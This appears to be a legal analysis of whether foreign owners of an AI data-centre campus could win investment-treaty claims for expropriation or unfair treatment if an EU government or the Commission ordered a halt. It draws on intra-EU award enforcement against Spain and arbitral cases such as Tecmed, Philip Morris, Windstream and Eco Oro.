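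The US Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal on 29 June 2026. The US law firm AGG, in *Sovereign Immunity in Flux*, stresses that the refusal does not endorse the appeals court's reasoning. The appeals court's ruling binds federal courts in Washington, where investors bring many such cases. Spain says that appeals courts based in New York and New Orleans first check whether the state agreed to arbitrate with the particular claimant.

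The US government had disagreed with the appeals court on this point, arguing in a May 2026 brief that judges should decide for themselves whether a state agreed to arbitrate with the investor. It still advised the Supreme Court not to take the case, because it thought Spain would lose anyway. It reasoned that Spain had consented unconditionally in the treaty, and that a state cannot use its internal law, which it took to include EU law, to escape a treaty obligation.

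Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Solicitor General Opposes Cert in Spain v. Blasket* warns that the US government's approach would let states reargue points they had already lost in arbitration. (The post discloses that the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton has helped holders of intra-EU awards to enforce them.) Spain plans to try this, according to Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*. Four more US judgments against Spain in October 2026 brought the total to 13, El Español reports in *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026).

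**Britain.** On 4 March 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Spain's claim of immunity in *The Kingdom of Spain v Infrastructure Services Luxembourg S.À.R.L* (2026). The judges held that a state that joins the ICSID Convention agrees that courts in other member countries may recognise ICSID awards against it. They did not need to decide whether Spain had validly agreed to arbitrate with these EU investors. The case concerned the same €101 million award that the Commission has forbidden Spain to pay.

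An English ruling has made ICSID awards harder to sell. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *English High Court rules assignees cannot enforce ICSID awards* reports that a buyer of an award cannot enforce it in England, although Australian and US courts have let buyers do so. An investor that would rather sell its award than spend years pursuing payment from a government would therefore get less for it.

In August 2025 the Federal Court of Australia ruled in *Blasket Renewable Investments LLC v Kingdom of Spain* (2025) that it must enforce four ICSID awards worth about €500 million in total. Spain argued that the awards did not bind it because, between EU members, the EU treaties take priority over the ICSID Convention or had changed it. The judge rejected both arguments and refused to let the European Commission intervene. *Australian Court Says Spain Can’t Escape Intra-EU Awards Worth 469M Euros*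 (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, quotes the finding that changes in EU law have "no relevance" to the court's duties under the Convention.

In October 2026, Singapore's courts also rejected Spain's appeal over an award of €291 million. El Español's report on the ruling, *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026), puts Spain's unpaid awards at 27, worth €1.75 billion.

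As that total shows, an investor can win a favourable judgment and still be far from getting paid. The ICSID Convention leaves a state's immunity from execution intact, so the investor still has to find property that a court will let it seize. Embassies and military equipment are normally protected, while commercial property is easier to seize. AGG reports that investors in Washington have even issued subpoenas about entities tied to Spain's national football team.

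### Investors from outside the EU

*Achmea* does not bar a Chinese, Emirati or US investor from using its own country's treaty with a member state. The Court ruled on agreements between member states and relied partly on the mutual trust that EU members owe each other's legal systems. Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute* reports that a Washington judge recently entered judgment against Spain on an award from a claim by the Japanese company Eurus Energy. Because Eurus is from outside the EU, its claim was not an intra-EU one.

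A tension remains in EU law. If a tribunal under the treaty between Germany and China had to judge a halt under the AI Act, it might also interpret EU law, and it could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. All three steps of *Achmea* would seem to apply.

The Court showed what it expects of a treaty with a non-EU country in Opinion 1/17 of April 2019, in which it approved the tribunal planned under CETA, the EU-Canada agreement. Several safeguards persuaded the Court:

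- The tribunal may apply only CETA and international law. It treats EU and national law as facts, follows the interpretation that the domestic courts have given, and cannot bind those courts.
- The EU decides whether a claim goes against the EU or a member state, so the tribunal never has to rule on how they divide their powers.
- The tribunal cannot question the level of public protection that the EU has chosen.

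The third safeguard would matter most after an AI halt. A CETA tribunal could examine whether an authority had treated a Canadian company fairly, but not whether the EU was right to tolerate so little risk from AI systems.

Most BITs between member states and other countries are older and contain none of these safeguards. A government could therefore argue that their arbitration clauses also violate EU law. No such rule currently exists, and EU legislation keeps these treaties in force, as Schreuer notes. A tribunal would probably reject the argument anyway, because China and the UAE never agreed to the EU treaties, which therefore cannot reduce their rights. A court inside the EU might be more receptive if an investor asked it to enforce the award, but this question is open.

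*Achmea* does not protect the UK either, because the UK has been a non-EU country for this purpose since Brexit. If it halted an AI system, an investor from an EU state that still has an investment treaty with the UK could bring a claim.

### When the Commission orders the halt

The host state is clearly responsible for a halt if its government closes a campus on its own initiative, but responsibility is harder to establish if the EU orders the closure.

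If the Commission acts alone and asks a developer to withdraw a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, the developer could bring a BIT claim only against a member state, because the member states' BITs do not bind the EU. It would have to argue that the state is responsible for what the Commission did. That claim would probably fail, because international law generally treats an organisation as separate from its members. The developer could instead ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months, or claim damages from the EU. To get damages, it would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, which is hard to prove.

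A halt that the Commission orders but a member state carries out is a more difficult case. For example, a binding Commission decision, under this or some future law, might require a government to shut down the campus, and national officials might then cut off its power. Schreuer's legal opinion deals with a similar arrangement in the new Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026. The Act would let the Commission identify high-risk technology suppliers, while national authorities would check that telecoms companies complied and penalise those that did not.

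Schreuer argues that a member state that breached its treaty with China by applying such rules would be liable whether EU law counts as domestic or international law. Domestic law does not excuse a treaty breach, even when it left the state no choice. If EU law is international law, the state has made conflicting promises to different countries, and its promise to China still binds it. Schreuer was writing for a law firm, but both arguments rest on well-established rules.

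The tribunal in *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012) reached a different result. Electrabel, a Belgian energy company, owned a Hungarian power plant that sold electricity under a long-term contract with a state-owned company. In 2008 the Commission decided that such contracts contained unlawful state aid and required Hungary to end them. Hungary did so, and Electrabel brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. The tribunal held that Hungary was responsible only for its own wrongful acts, and that carrying out a binding EU decision could not by itself make it liable.

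The Electrabel case is a weak precedent for a government facing a Chinese or Emirati claimant, for two reasons. The EU was a party to the Energy Charter Treaty, which expressly recognises that organisations like the EU can bind their members. Electrabel was also Belgian, so its home state had accepted the Commission's powers. Neither is true of an Emirati company's claim under a treaty between Germany and the UAE, so Schreuer's view seems stronger there.

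In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), Ireland had impounded an aircraft because a European regulation on sanctions against Yugoslavia required it to. The European Court of Human Rights held that Ireland was still responsible under the European Convention on Human Rights, although European law left it no choice. The court found no violation, partly because it presumed that the European Community protected rights well enough. An investment tribunal could similarly hold a state responsible for a halt and still find the halt lawful under the treaty.

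*Electrabel* would also protect a government only for what the Commission required. If the Commission ordered the campus to stop for 90 days and the government kept it shut for 270, the government would be responsible for the last 180 days. It would probably also have to pay any award in full. EU rules from 2014 divide such costs between the EU and its member states, but only for treaties to which the EU is a party.

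### The Irish subsidiary and the Emirati fund

Ireland's only BIT was with Czechia, and it ended in 2011, so the US lab's Irish subsidiary would have no treaty claim over the campus even without *Achmea*. The subsidiary can still challenge the halt in the courts of the state that ordered it, and seek damages there if the state seriously breached EU law.

Where the lab's US parent company is covered by a treaty, as in Poland or Romania, it would claim in its own name, and the intermediate Irish company would not make this an intra-EU claim. Likewise, if the Emirati fund owns the campus through a Luxembourg company, the fund itself should bring the claim, provided its treaty covers investments held indirectly.

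The fund would also have to consider where it might need to collect an award. Against Germany or France, it could avoid a legal seat by choosing ICSID arbitration, if the treaty offers it. A claim against Poland, which is not an ICSID member, would need a seat, and the fund would do better with one outside the EU, such as London, Geneva or Singapore. A court at an EU seat such as Warsaw or Stockholm might extend *Achmea* to treaties with non-EU countries and set the award aside, making it much harder to enforce elsewhere.

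## When a halt counts as indirect expropriation

A company that can bring a treaty claim before a tribunal must still show that the halt broke one of the state's promises in the treaty. The promise not to expropriate without compensation is usually the most expensive to break, because the state then owes the market value of what it took. But a temporary halt will rarely amount to expropriation, and even a permanent one may not if the government acted in good faith against a real danger. The company's best case would be against a government that took over the site or the model and used it. These predictions are inferences from cases in other industries.

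### What the company has to prove

Direct expropriation means that the state takes legal title or seizes the property outright. Lightfoot and colleagues give the example of *Sedelmayer v. Russia*, in which a presidential decree transferred a building to a government department although a joint venture had a long-term right to use it. An emergency halt would seldom look like that. The owner of a closed data centre still owns it, so it would have to argue indirect expropriation and prove three things:

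1. The halt deprived it of most of the investment's value, use or control.
2. The deprivation lasted long enough, or was certain to last.
3. The halt was not ordinary regulation, which a state may adopt without paying.

The first element, which lawyers call substantial deprivation, is hard to prove. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), a case about cigarette packaging, the tribunal held that there is no expropriation as long as the investment keeps sufficient value. It relied on the earlier *LG&E v. Argentina*, where the tribunal said that lower profits are not enough if the business continues to operate. A lab that lost half its European revenue because of a halt would therefore probably fail on this element.

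Treaties allow a state to expropriate only if it pays compensation and, normally, acts for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process. The treaty between the UK and Egypt, for example, requires "prompt, adequate and effective compensation" at the market value just before the taking or its announcement, whichever came earlier. The state has to meet every condition, so if closing a campus is an expropriation, it must pay even if it had an excellent reason for the closure. It owes nothing under the expropriation clause if the closure is ordinary regulation, however much the owner lost. Most of the argument in an AI case would therefore be about the third element.

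### Whether a good reason removes the duty to pay

Some tribunals look mainly at what the measure did to the owner. The award lawyers most often cite for this approach concerns Santa Elena, a coastal estate of about 15,800 hectares in Costa Rica. A mostly American-owned company had bought it for about $395,000 to build a resort. In May 1978 the government expropriated it to enlarge a national park. The company accepted the taking, but the two sides were still arguing about the price two decades later.

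In ICSID's *Final Award* (2000), the tribunal held that Costa Rica's environmental purpose changed neither its duty to pay compensation nor the amount. The tribunal declined to analyse Costa Rica's evidence that international law obliged the country to protect the site. On this reasoning, a government that had expropriated a data centre could not reduce the compensation it owed by proving that the model inside was dangerous.

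But Costa Rica had admitted that it expropriated the land. The tribunal had to decide only when the taking happened and what the land was worth, so it never had to distinguish expropriation from regulation. *Tippetts* (1984), a decision of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, is a better authority for looking at effects. It held that a government's intent matters less than the effect of its measures on the owner. But that case involved a government taking control of a business, not a general safety rule.

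Other tribunals weigh the owner's loss against the public interest. The leading example is *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003). Tecmed, a Spanish company, operated a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo that residents wanted gone. In July 1998 federal, state and local authorities declared that inspections had found no evidence of a risk to health or ecosystems. The company offered to move the landfill at its own expense once it had a new site. In November, before a site had been chosen, Mexico's environmental agency refused to renew the landfill's permit.

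The ICSID tribunal first found that the investment had lost its value, because the closure was permanent and nobody would buy land that held ten years of hazardous waste. It then asked whether the refusal was proportionate to the public interest behind it. It concluded that the agency had responded mainly to political pressure and that there was no emergency serious enough to justify the loss. It ordered Mexico to pay about $5.5 million. IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2011), a case summary by a sustainable development think tank, lists both proportionality and the "sole effects" test among its keywords.

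Under this approach, a government that halts an AI system would need evidence of how serious and how likely the harm was, and an explanation of why a milder measure would not have worked. Evidence of public fear would help much less.

Under the police powers doctrine, the approach most favourable to governments, good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is normally not expropriation. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian methanol producer challenged California's ban on MTBE, a petrol additive made with methanol that had contaminated groundwater. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way. A lab could try to use this exception if the host government had promised in writing not to restrict training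 on the campus, but a minister's speech welcoming AI investment would not be enough.

The facts of *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006) are closer to an emergency halt. On 16 June 2000 the Czech central bank put IPB, one of the country's largest banks, into forced administration to prevent its collapse. Three days later the administrator sold the bank's business to a competitor. Saluka, a Dutch company in the Japanese Nomura group that held a large stake in IPB, claimed $1.9 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Saluka v. Czech Republic* page. The tribunal accepted that Saluka had lost its investment, but held that the central bank's intervention was permissible regulation and therefore not an expropriation. It admitted that international law did not yet have a precise line between the two. The Czech Republic still lost the case because it had treated IPB unfairly before the intervention.

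A regulator can therefore destroy an investment over a weekend without expropriating it. But the Czech central bank was using an established supervisory power and had financial evidence. An authority that closed an AI campus under a vaguely worded public-safety law would have a weaker case.

*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* gives the fullest account of the doctrine. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of cigarette packs and allowed only one variant of each brand, which forced the company to withdraw seven of its 13 products. The tribunal found no substantial deprivation because the local business had become more profitable within a few years. It also held that the rules were a valid exercise of police powers because Uruguay had acted in good faith, proportionately and without discrimination.

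The tribunal did not require Uruguay to prove how much each rule had reduced smoking. It thought such proof might be impossible, and accepted that the measures were capable of contributing to public health. The same reasoning would help a government that stopped a model before it caused harm, and so could never prove what would have happened. The comparison has limits, because the dangers of smoking are much better documented than those of any particular AI model, and Uruguay was also carrying out an international convention on tobacco control.

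The Uruguay treaty did not mention police powers. The tribunal read the doctrine into it through a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that requires interpreters to take other relevant international law into account. Ranjan (2018), in *Police Powers, Indirect Expropriation in International Investment Law*, criticises this part of the reasoning but recognises that the outcome matters to the wider debate about states' right to regulate.

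Arbitrators do not have to follow earlier awards, so a government cannot be sure which approach it will face. The Philip Morris tribunal found that decisions since 2000 had consistently moved towards recognising police powers, and it treated proportionality as one of the conditions for using them. A tribunal today would therefore probably examine the danger, the evidence for it and the alternatives to a halt. An arbitrator who gave more weight to the effect on the owner could still find that a permanent closure requires compensation.

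### What newer treaties change

Since about 2004, many states have defined indirect expropriation in annexes to their treaties. The US model treaties of 2004 and 2012 provide that non-discriminatory measures to protect public health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". CETA, the EU-Canada agreement, limits the exception to cases where a measure's impact is so severe in light of its purpose that it appears manifestly excessive. Its annex also requires tribunals to consider how long the measure lasted, what the investor could reasonably expect, and the measure's object and context. A fall in the investment's value does not by itself prove expropriation.

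Under CETA's annex on expropriation, a Canadian company would have to show that a halt was grossly out of proportion to the danger, which would be very difficult if the authority had a credible technical assessment. Most of the treaties that US, Chinese and Emirati companies could use against EU members are older and have no such annex. The Philip Morris tribunal thought that these annexes merely reflect general international law, so a government could rely on the same principle under an older treaty, but it would have to persuade the arbitrators that the principle applies.

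A state can still lose an expropriation claim when the treaty has an annex, as Peru did under its trade agreement with Canada in *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017). In 2007 Peru authorised Bear Creek, a Canadian mining company, to hold mining rights near the Bolivian border, where foreigners need special permission. Local communities, many of them indigenous, protested against the company's planned Santa Ana silver mine. The protests grew so large that the government revoked the authorisation in June 2011. It had met the protesters' representatives beforehand but had not heard the company.

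The tribunal found an indirect expropriation. It refused to apply the police powers doctrine as a separate defence because the agreement already contained a detailed list of exceptions. IISD classifies the case under both environmental permitting and indigenous rights. The case shows that a government can have an understandable reason to act and still have to pay compensation.

Opposition to data centres could put a European government in Peru's position. Quinn Emanuel distinguishes a non-discriminatory pause, supported by evidence and due process, from a reversal aimed at one project after the state has approved it. Peru and Mexico both made that kind of reversal. A government that closed a foreign-owned data centre during protests would have a much stronger defence if it had first documented a danger independent of the protests and given the owner a chance to respond.

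### How long is long enough

Most emergency halts begin as temporary orders, and tribunals disagree on whether a temporary loss can be an expropriation. The *Tecmed* tribunal described expropriation as irreversible and permanent. The looser *Tippetts* test requires only that the deprivation be "not merely ephemeral". Two cases with interferences of similar length show that the number of months does not decide the matter.

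In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000), a state-owned company seized two hotels by force from Wena, the British firm that leased and ran them. The police did nothing to restore the hotels to Wena. Wena got them back nearly a year later, after the state-owned company had auctioned much of the furniture in one of them. Egypt argued that the loss was merely ephemeral, but an ICSID tribunal disagreed and found an expropriation.

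In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), an American waste company had planned to import PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, from Canada and treat them. Canada closed the border to PCB exports from November 1995 to February 1997, almost 15 months. The tribunal found that Canada's main purpose was to protect its own waste industry, and that the closure breached its promises of equal treatment and a minimum standard of treatment. It still rejected the expropriation claim, because Canada had only delayed a business opportunity and had not taken property for itself or passed it to anyone else.

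| Case | What the state did | Length | Expropriation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* | Let a state company seize and strip two hotels | Nearly a year | Yes |
| *S.D. Myers v. Canada* | Closed the border to exports of PCB waste | Almost 15 months | No |

The interference in Wena was shorter than in S.D. Myers, but only Wena's was found to be an expropriation. Wena had lost possession of its property, while S.D. Myers had lost access to a supply of waste. A closed AI campus would fall between the two, because its owner could not run it but no one else would be occupying it or selling the equipment.

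*Wena* is also weaker support for temporary expropriation than it first appears. In 2004 Wena applied to ICSID for an interpretation of the award, and a new tribunal concluded that the deprivation had been so profound as to be total and permanent, even though Wena had recovered the buildings. An AI company therefore could not rely on the award's "nearly a year" as the minimum length for a temporary expropriation.

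In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal said that an expropriation generally has to be permanent, except when an investment's success depends on doing certain things at specific moments. A lab could argue that training an advanced model is such an investment, because competitors may already offer something better if the model is months late. This argument seems stronger for a single model than for a campus, which can be used to train the next one. The argument is untested, and a tribunal might see a late product as an ordinary business loss.

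A halt that was lawful when it began can also become harder to defend as it continues. In the *Bischoff* case of 1903, Venezuelan police had taken a German resident's carriage during a smallpox epidemic. The claims commission held that a state is not liable for reasonable police measures in an epidemic, but that Venezuela was liable for keeping the carriage too long. The *Santa Elena* tribunal similarly recognised that a decree can become a taking if it freezes the owner's use of the property and the government does not complete the process within a reasonable time. A government that kept renewing a 90-day order without reviewing the danger would risk such a finding.

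### One model, one campus or the whole business

Whether a loss is substantial depends on what the tribunal compares it with. A lab that must abandon an unfinished model loses all of that model, but perhaps only a small part of its business in the country.

Philip Morris argued that each banned cigarette variant was a separate investment. Uruguay replied with the example of an investor who owns 13 buildings. If the state takes one of them, Uruguay argued, that is an expropriation, but if a general rule forbids the use of seven because they contain asbestos, a tribunal should look at the investor's whole holding. The tribunal noted that earlier awards supported both approaches and that the answer depends on the facts. It considered the whole business because the packaging rules had affected all of it.

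In the hypothetical campus case, this approach might help the Emirati fund's claim and hurt the US lab's. If the campus is the fund's only investment in the country, closing it affects the fund's whole local business. But the lab may also have offices, customers and rented computing elsewhere in the country, which would keep some value.

The state would also point out that the campus has other uses. Its chips can run finished models, train smaller ones or serve other customers, and the owner can move or sell them. The buildings and the grid connection are harder to reuse. The *Tecmed* tribunal considered it important that the landfill had no other use, but it also judged the loss from the investor's point of view at the time of the investment. The fund could argue that it had paid for a site to train the largest models, and that a site usable only for other work is a different investment.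 That argument would probably fail if other tenants would pay a similar rent.

### Four halts

**A 30-day stop** would almost certainly not be an expropriation. If the chips are useful for five years, 30 days is less than 2% of their useful life. An order that stopped only one training run would cost the fund even less, because it could rent the chips to someone else. The lab could rely on the exception from *LG&E* if the stop made it miss a one-time opportunity, such as the deadline for a large contract, but it would need strong evidence that the delay had destroyed the model's value.

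**A nine-month stop with reviews** is a closer case, but the state would still probably win. Nine months is about 15% of the chips' useful life and shorter than the border closure in *S.D. Myers*. Genuine reviews would help the government by showing that it was still responding to a danger and by giving the owner a realistic prospect of reopening. But that prospect would mean little if the fund's tenant had left and its lenders had taken over the campus in the meantime, and the fund could then argue that the temporary order had caused a permanent loss. If the government made the order permanent after nine months, as in the hypothetical case, a tribunal might treat the whole series of orders as a single expropriation.

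**A permanent ban on training above a compute limit**, a cap on the total calculation used to train a model, would last long enough to qualify as indirect expropriation. But a cap that applied to everyone would resemble the bans in *Methanex* and *Philip Morris*, and the campus could still run models and train smaller ones. The fund would have a better case if the site suited only very large training runs and no other customer wanted it. The lab could claim that its unfinished model was a separate investment, but a tribunal would probably consider its local business as a whole, as in *Philip Morris*. Either company would have a stronger case if the government had set the limit just below the size of one foreign lab's next model while leaving domestic labs unaffected, or had promised the campus an exemption.

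**Forced deletion or seizure of model weights** could be an expropriation even if it took only minutes, provided the weights count as a protected investment. Deleting the only copy would permanently destroy the model. A lab with another copy in the United States would lose much less if its local copy were deleted, although its local business might still lose its product. The government could defend a deletion as a police measure, like destroying contaminated food, if it could show that the model was dangerous and that locking it away would not have been enough.

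Seizure is harder to judge because the state can take a copy while the lab keeps its own. The lab could still use and sell the model, but much of the model's value may depend on nobody else having it. Eftekhar similarly argues that rules forcing companies to reveal their algorithms could amount to indirect expropriation if the disclosure substantially destroyed the investment's value. A copy that investigators kept in a secure facility for a safety test would probably not have that effect. The government would find it much harder to rely on police powers if it ran the model for its own ministries or gave it to a domestic competitor, because it would be using the property rather than protecting the public from it. A government that took over a site's management, as the Dutch authorities temporarily did at Nexperia, could face a similar claim even if the site's chips never stopped running.

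## When a halt counts as unfair treatment

A company that cannot prove expropriation can still win on fair and equitable treatment (FET), as Saluka and S.D. Myers did. FET concerns how the state behaved, so the company need not show that its investment lost nearly all its value. Even a 30-day stop could breach the standard if the authority singled out one lab or ignored its own rules. Lightfoot and colleagues report that almost 95% of investment treaties contain some version of FET. But Chinese companies could not rely on it directly in the 12 EU members with narrow arbitration clauses.

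An emergency halt that responds to a genuine concern would probably not be unfair in itself, even if the science is uncertain. A government runs a greater risk if it keeps the halt in place in the following months without investigating the danger or deciding what happens next. This is an inference from two cases, one about wind turbines in Canada and one about a gold mine in Colombia.

### Two versions of the standard

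Many older European treaties guarantee fair and equitable treatment without defining it. Tribunals have read these free-standing clauses broadly, and usually hold that they protect an investor's legitimate expectations. The US treaties with central and eastern European countries also guarantee fair and equitable treatment, and add that treatment may never fall below what international law requires.

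Other treaties, including NAFTA and the trade agreement between Canada and Colombia, limit FET to the customary minimum standard, the least that general international law requires a state to give any foreigner. The classic statement of this standard comes from the 1926 *Neer* case, about Mexico's investigation of an American's murder, which required outrageous conduct or something close to it for a breach. Tribunals now mostly accept that the standard demands more of states than it did then, but a company still has to prove serious misconduct. The United States and Canada argue that the minimum standard does not protect expectations at all.

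In theory, a tribunal should work out the minimum standard from what states do and accept as law. In *Windstream v. Canada* (2016), neither side offered such evidence, so the tribunal relied on earlier awards and legal scholarship. Tribunals' habit of relying on these sources has brought the two versions closer together.

The Canadian and Colombian cases below both applied the minimum standard. Conduct that breached it would normally breach a free-standing European clause too, so these cases can also help an investor in Europe. CETA, the EU-Canada agreement, is stricter for investors and lists the kinds of conduct that count, such as manifest arbitrariness and a fundamental breach of due process.

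### What the company has to show

An FET claim over a halt could rely on any of four elements:

- **Legitimate expectations.** The state's conduct gave the investor a reasonable expectation, the investor relied on it, and the state caused a loss by going back on it.
- **Arbitrariness.** The measure harmed the investor without serving any apparent legitimate purpose, or the authority acted on prejudice or whim. In the ELSI case, the International Court of Justice described an arbitrary act as one that "shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of juridical propriety".
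- **Due process.** The authority gave no reasons, no chance to respond or no real review. Under the minimum standard, only a serious failure counts.
- **Discrimination.** The state treated comparable investors differently without a good reason.

Tribunals are not supposed to redo the regulator's work. In *Cargill v. Mexico* (2009), a case about sweeteners, the tribunal said that a measure is not arbitrary just because an agency weighed the factors wrongly. Gary Born, who partly dissented in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, still agreed that regulators deserve substantial deference. Abruptness alone may not make a halt unfair. Mealey's *Split Tribunal Rejects Taxicab App Developers’ Claims Against Mexico* (2026) reports that an award published in May 2026 rejected NAFTA claims over Mexico's sudden cancellation of a contract for a taxi-hailing app, although one arbitrator thought the cancellation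 was political.

### *Windstream*: a precautionary moratorium

Windstream, a US company, planned to build 130 wind turbines in Lake Ontario. In August 2010 it signed a contract to sell the electricity to the Ontario Power Authority, a public agency. That autumn the provincial government began to have doubts. Two thirds of the public comments it had received opposed offshore wind, but officials did not tell Windstream that they were reconsidering.

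On 11 February 2011, officials told Windstream on a conference call that there were gaps in the science on wind farms in freshwater lakes, but that its project could go ahead once the studies were complete. The same day, Ontario announced that it would not proceed with offshore wind. Windstream and the agency negotiated for more than a year without success. By May 2012, the delay had given the agency a right to terminate the contract, and nobody would finance the project. Windstream claimed about CAD 475 million from Canada, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page.

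The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, has published the award. The tribunal rejected Windstream's expropriation claim because the contract was still formally in force and the company could still recover a CAD 6 million security deposit. The tribunal valued the whole project at about CAD 31.2 million, so on those figures the claim failed even though Windstream had lost around 80% of its investment.

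The tribunal also did not find the moratorium itself unfair. Electricity prices and a coming election had influenced the decision, but the government acted at least partly on a genuine concern that it lacked the science to decide how far turbines should be from the shore. The tribunal thought the process could have been more transparent, but did not consider this a breach.

Canada lost because the tribunal found it unfair and inequitable that Ontario then left Windstream in "legal and contractual limbo". The government completed few of the studies it had said it needed, partly for lack of funding, and its lawyer confirmed at the hearing that it planned no more. It did not finish the research and revive the contract, nor did it ban offshore wind and lawfully end the contract.

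The NAFTA tribunal ordered Canada to pay Windstream, a U.S. wind power developer, CAD 25,182,900 in damages and half of its legal costs. The total came to more than CAD 28 million, according to IISD's *NAFTA tribunal orders Canada to pay U.S. wind power developer*, and Ontario paid it in full.

The moratorium continued, and in February 2020 the agency's successor terminated the contract. Windstream brought a second claim that December for at least CAD 284.7 million, arguing that Ontario had now destroyed the investment altogether. Transnational Dispute Management's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026) reproduces parts of the award of 20 April 2026, in which a new tribunal rejected every claim. The tribunal found no expropriation and no further unfair treatment, and left each side to pay its own costs.

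The scope of the first award is unclear. A blog post, *The Windstream Investment Arbitration* (2016), asks whether the tribunal applied a very broad standard or a very narrow one, since governments often fail to clear up regulatory uncertainty. The narrower reading seems better because Ontario gave a scientific reason for the moratorium but then did little about it, and it could have told the agency how to resolve the contract but chose not to.

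An AI halt could easily have the same result, because researchers are still working out how to test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. If a government closed the campus until better tests existed, it would need to show who was developing those tests, who was paying for them and when it expected results. The campus owner might lack the kind of contract Windstream had with a public agency, which would weaken its claim. But unlike Windstream, it would already have built its project and would be losing money every day.

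### *Eco Oro*: a mining ban to protect water

Eco Oro, a Canadian company, held a gold and silver concession in the Colombian Andes. More than half of it overlapped with a páramo, a high-altitude wetland ecosystem. Páramos supply much of Colombia's water, and the country banned mining in them in 2010.

The authorities then sent the company contradictory signals for years. They extended its exploration period and declared the project to be of national interest. In 2014 they published the páramo's boundaries, with exceptions to the ban. Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down the exceptions in 2016 and the boundaries a year later, because the government had not consulted the public on the boundaries. Without setting new ones, the authorities ordered Eco Oro to submit its construction plan within 30 days or risk a fine. The company gave up the concession in March 2019.

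In September 2021 the tribunal split differently on separate claims, as IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021) explains. One majority rejected the expropriation claim. It accepted that Eco Oro had lost a substantial part of its investment, but considered the ban a good-faith measure to protect the environment. It also took account of the precautionary principle, under which a state may act against a serious danger before the science is certain.

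A different majority found a breach of the minimum standard because Colombia had granted the concession knowing about the overlap, kept encouraging the company, and then failed to provide predictable rules. The majority also found this conduct bad enough to be arbitrary. In the decision, published in the case database italaw, it described Colombia's approach to the boundary as "arbitrary vacillation and inaction". It particularly objected that Colombia took extra time to draw the boundary while refusing Eco Oro extra time to submit its plan.

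The treaty had an exception for measures necessary to protect life, health and natural resources. Colombia argued that a measure covered by this exception requires no compensation, and Canada, the other party to the treaty, agreed. The majority held instead that the exception allows a state to keep such a measure but does not release it from paying for the damage. Philippe Sands, the dissenting arbitrator, objected in an opinion on italaw that the majority had not respected the treaty's text and was likely to undermine environmental protection. His objection seems strong, since the two states that wrote the treaty agreed on what the exception meant. The tribunal awarded Eco Oro zero damages in 2024.

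Another Canadian company, Red Eagle, challenged the same policy under the same treaty and lost in February 2024. Contreras and Villegas (2024) emphasise in *Red Eagle v. Colombia* that the company had no vested right to mine. MiningWatch Canada, a campaign group, notes that Red Eagle also knew of the ban on mining in páramos. An AI campus already running with all its permits would have firmer rights than Red Eagle did, but its owner might face the same problem if it knew about the rules.

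### What a data-centre investor can expect

Some of what governments say to attract data centres could matter in a later case. Two disputes over Canadian mobile licences show the difference between a promise and a policy. Mondaq's *When Governments Move the Goalposts* explains that in *Quadrangle*, a Canadian court found that the government had repeatedly promised investors that they could transfer their licences to established operators after five years. The promise was central to their decision to invest. In *Global Telecom v. Canada*, an arbitration, the investor relied on policy documents and lost.

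As under *Methanex*, a written promise not to restrict training on the campus would therefore count for much more than a speech welcoming AI. A building permit or a grid connection would fall in between, because it gives the owner permission to build or draw power, but no assurance that its tenant may train any model it likes. The *Eco Oro* majority did give weight to official encouragement, so the fund would probably cite it if the government had declared the campus a strategic project and shown it off to other investors.

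Without a specific promise, the investor has to accept that laws change. In *Mobil v. Canada* (2012), the tribunal held that the minimum standard was never meant to be "a guarantee against regulatory change". European cases under the free-standing standard in the Energy Charter Treaty have had mixed results. Spain lost many over its cuts to renewable energy support, but a tribunal unanimously rejected a €353 million claim over Germany's new wind power rules, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors’ 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026).

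Eftekhar argues that strict new AI rules could frustrate the expectations of a company that invested when a country had none. The argument is weak for recent investments in the EU. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024 with a power to have models withdrawn. Laws that let authorities close dangerous sites are much older. The fund could reply that the AI Act's power does not cover a campus, and that it had no reason to expect the government to use an old safety law instead. This reply might help if the government used the law well beyond its purpose. Otherwise the fund would do better to argue that it expected the authorities to follow their own procedures.

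### Developers' own warnings

AI developers' own warnings have given governments an unusual argument. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The same month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely.

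A government would argue that a company that asks for limits cannot claim it expected none. No tribunal is known to have ruled on this argument, but it is reasonable and would probably defeat a claim that the company expected nobody to intervene.

This argument works less well against narrower claims. Tribunals usually assess expectations at the time of the investment, so a statement from November 2026 is weak evidence of what a lab expected when it signed a lease in 2024. The 2023 statement would be more useful. The employees' fears are not the company's official position, although the government could ask the tribunal to order the lab to hand over internal documents on the same subject. The Emirati fund never issued any warning, so the government could only argue that a careful investor would have read its tenant's warnings.

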